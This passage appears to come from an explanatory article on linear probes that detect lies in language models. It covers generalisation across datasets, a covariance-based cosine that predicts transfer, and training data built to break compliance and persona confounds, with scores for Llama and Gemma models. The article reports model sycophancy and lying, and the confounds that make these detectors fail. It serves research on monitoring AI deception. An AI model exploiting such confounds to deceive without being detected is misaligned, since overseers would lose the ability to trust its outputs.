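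Using a variety of training datasets mattered much more than using many examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Still, logistic regression reached 79.1% when the training data also included examples from the test datasets, so the probe loses about ten points on tasks it wasn't trained on.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of data together, including sycophantic lying, and it did well on each kind. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on one kind often fail on another. The result shows that one set of weights can work for all of these kinds. But every kind was in the training data, so the result doesn't show how the probe would do on a new one.

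The general direction might also be a mixture of several specific ones. Suppose sycophantic lies and factual errors show up along different directions in the hidden state, and the hidden state varies little along each direction in examples of the other kind. Adding the two directions would then give a probe that works on both, even though the model has no single representation of truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. When they shifted a smaller Llama model's hidden state along the specific directions, most of these shifts made the model slightly more confident in correct answers, while shifting it along the general direction made it slightly less confident.

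They also found a measure that predicts transfer closely. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and test data with covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

This measure, which is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data, accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. If probe B, trained on the same kind of data as the test data, separates true from false there, then any probe whose output closely follows B's will too. The measure therefore explains when transfer works, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because someone has to train probe B first.

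### Training sets that break the confound

A more direct response is to identify the confounds a probe follows and add training examples in which they predict the wrong label. The new probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does this. Part of its training data consists of ordinary true and false statements, some of them negated, about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In the rest, the system prompt instructs the model to give the same answer to every question. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The label depends only on correctness, so "Yes" is labelled correct even though it disobeys the instruction. The wrong answer is also the more likely one, with over 99% of the probability that the model gives to the two answers.

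Von Klinski and colleagues added the changes one at a time, which makes it possible to see what each contributed on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat format, token that ends the turn | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, with disobedient correct answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

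(The full version of the new probe, which adds the chemical symbols as a third topic, scores 0.976 and 1.000.)

Reading a different token produced most of the improvement in the shared-persona condition but barely changed the compliance score, which rose when disobedient answers were added to the training data. The chat-format probe scored 0.105 on compliance and the full new probe scored 1.000. Both read layer 20, so the difference comes from the training data, not the layer. A layer sweep on the original training data would not be expected to find this improvement, because compliance and truth go together in those data.

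The perfect scores on the three confound tests are less impressive than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with those confounds in mind. They say the result is not very surprising. The persona answers are a better test, because none of the training data involve characters with false beliefs. In the shared-persona condition, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. These are averages, and some cases were weaker, with the lowest score being 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. On that model, the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt did slightly better overall, scoring 0.934.

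Von Klinski and colleagues list other limits. They created the characters with a system prompt and tested single answers, whereas models sometimes drift into a harmful character over a long conversation. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters. They also expect that many confounds remain undiscovered and may cause their own probe to fail. Results from the "Did you lie?" probe support this concern. On Gemma 4, it scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests and 1.000 on persona answers with their own prompts, but only 0.171 when both answers shared a prompt.
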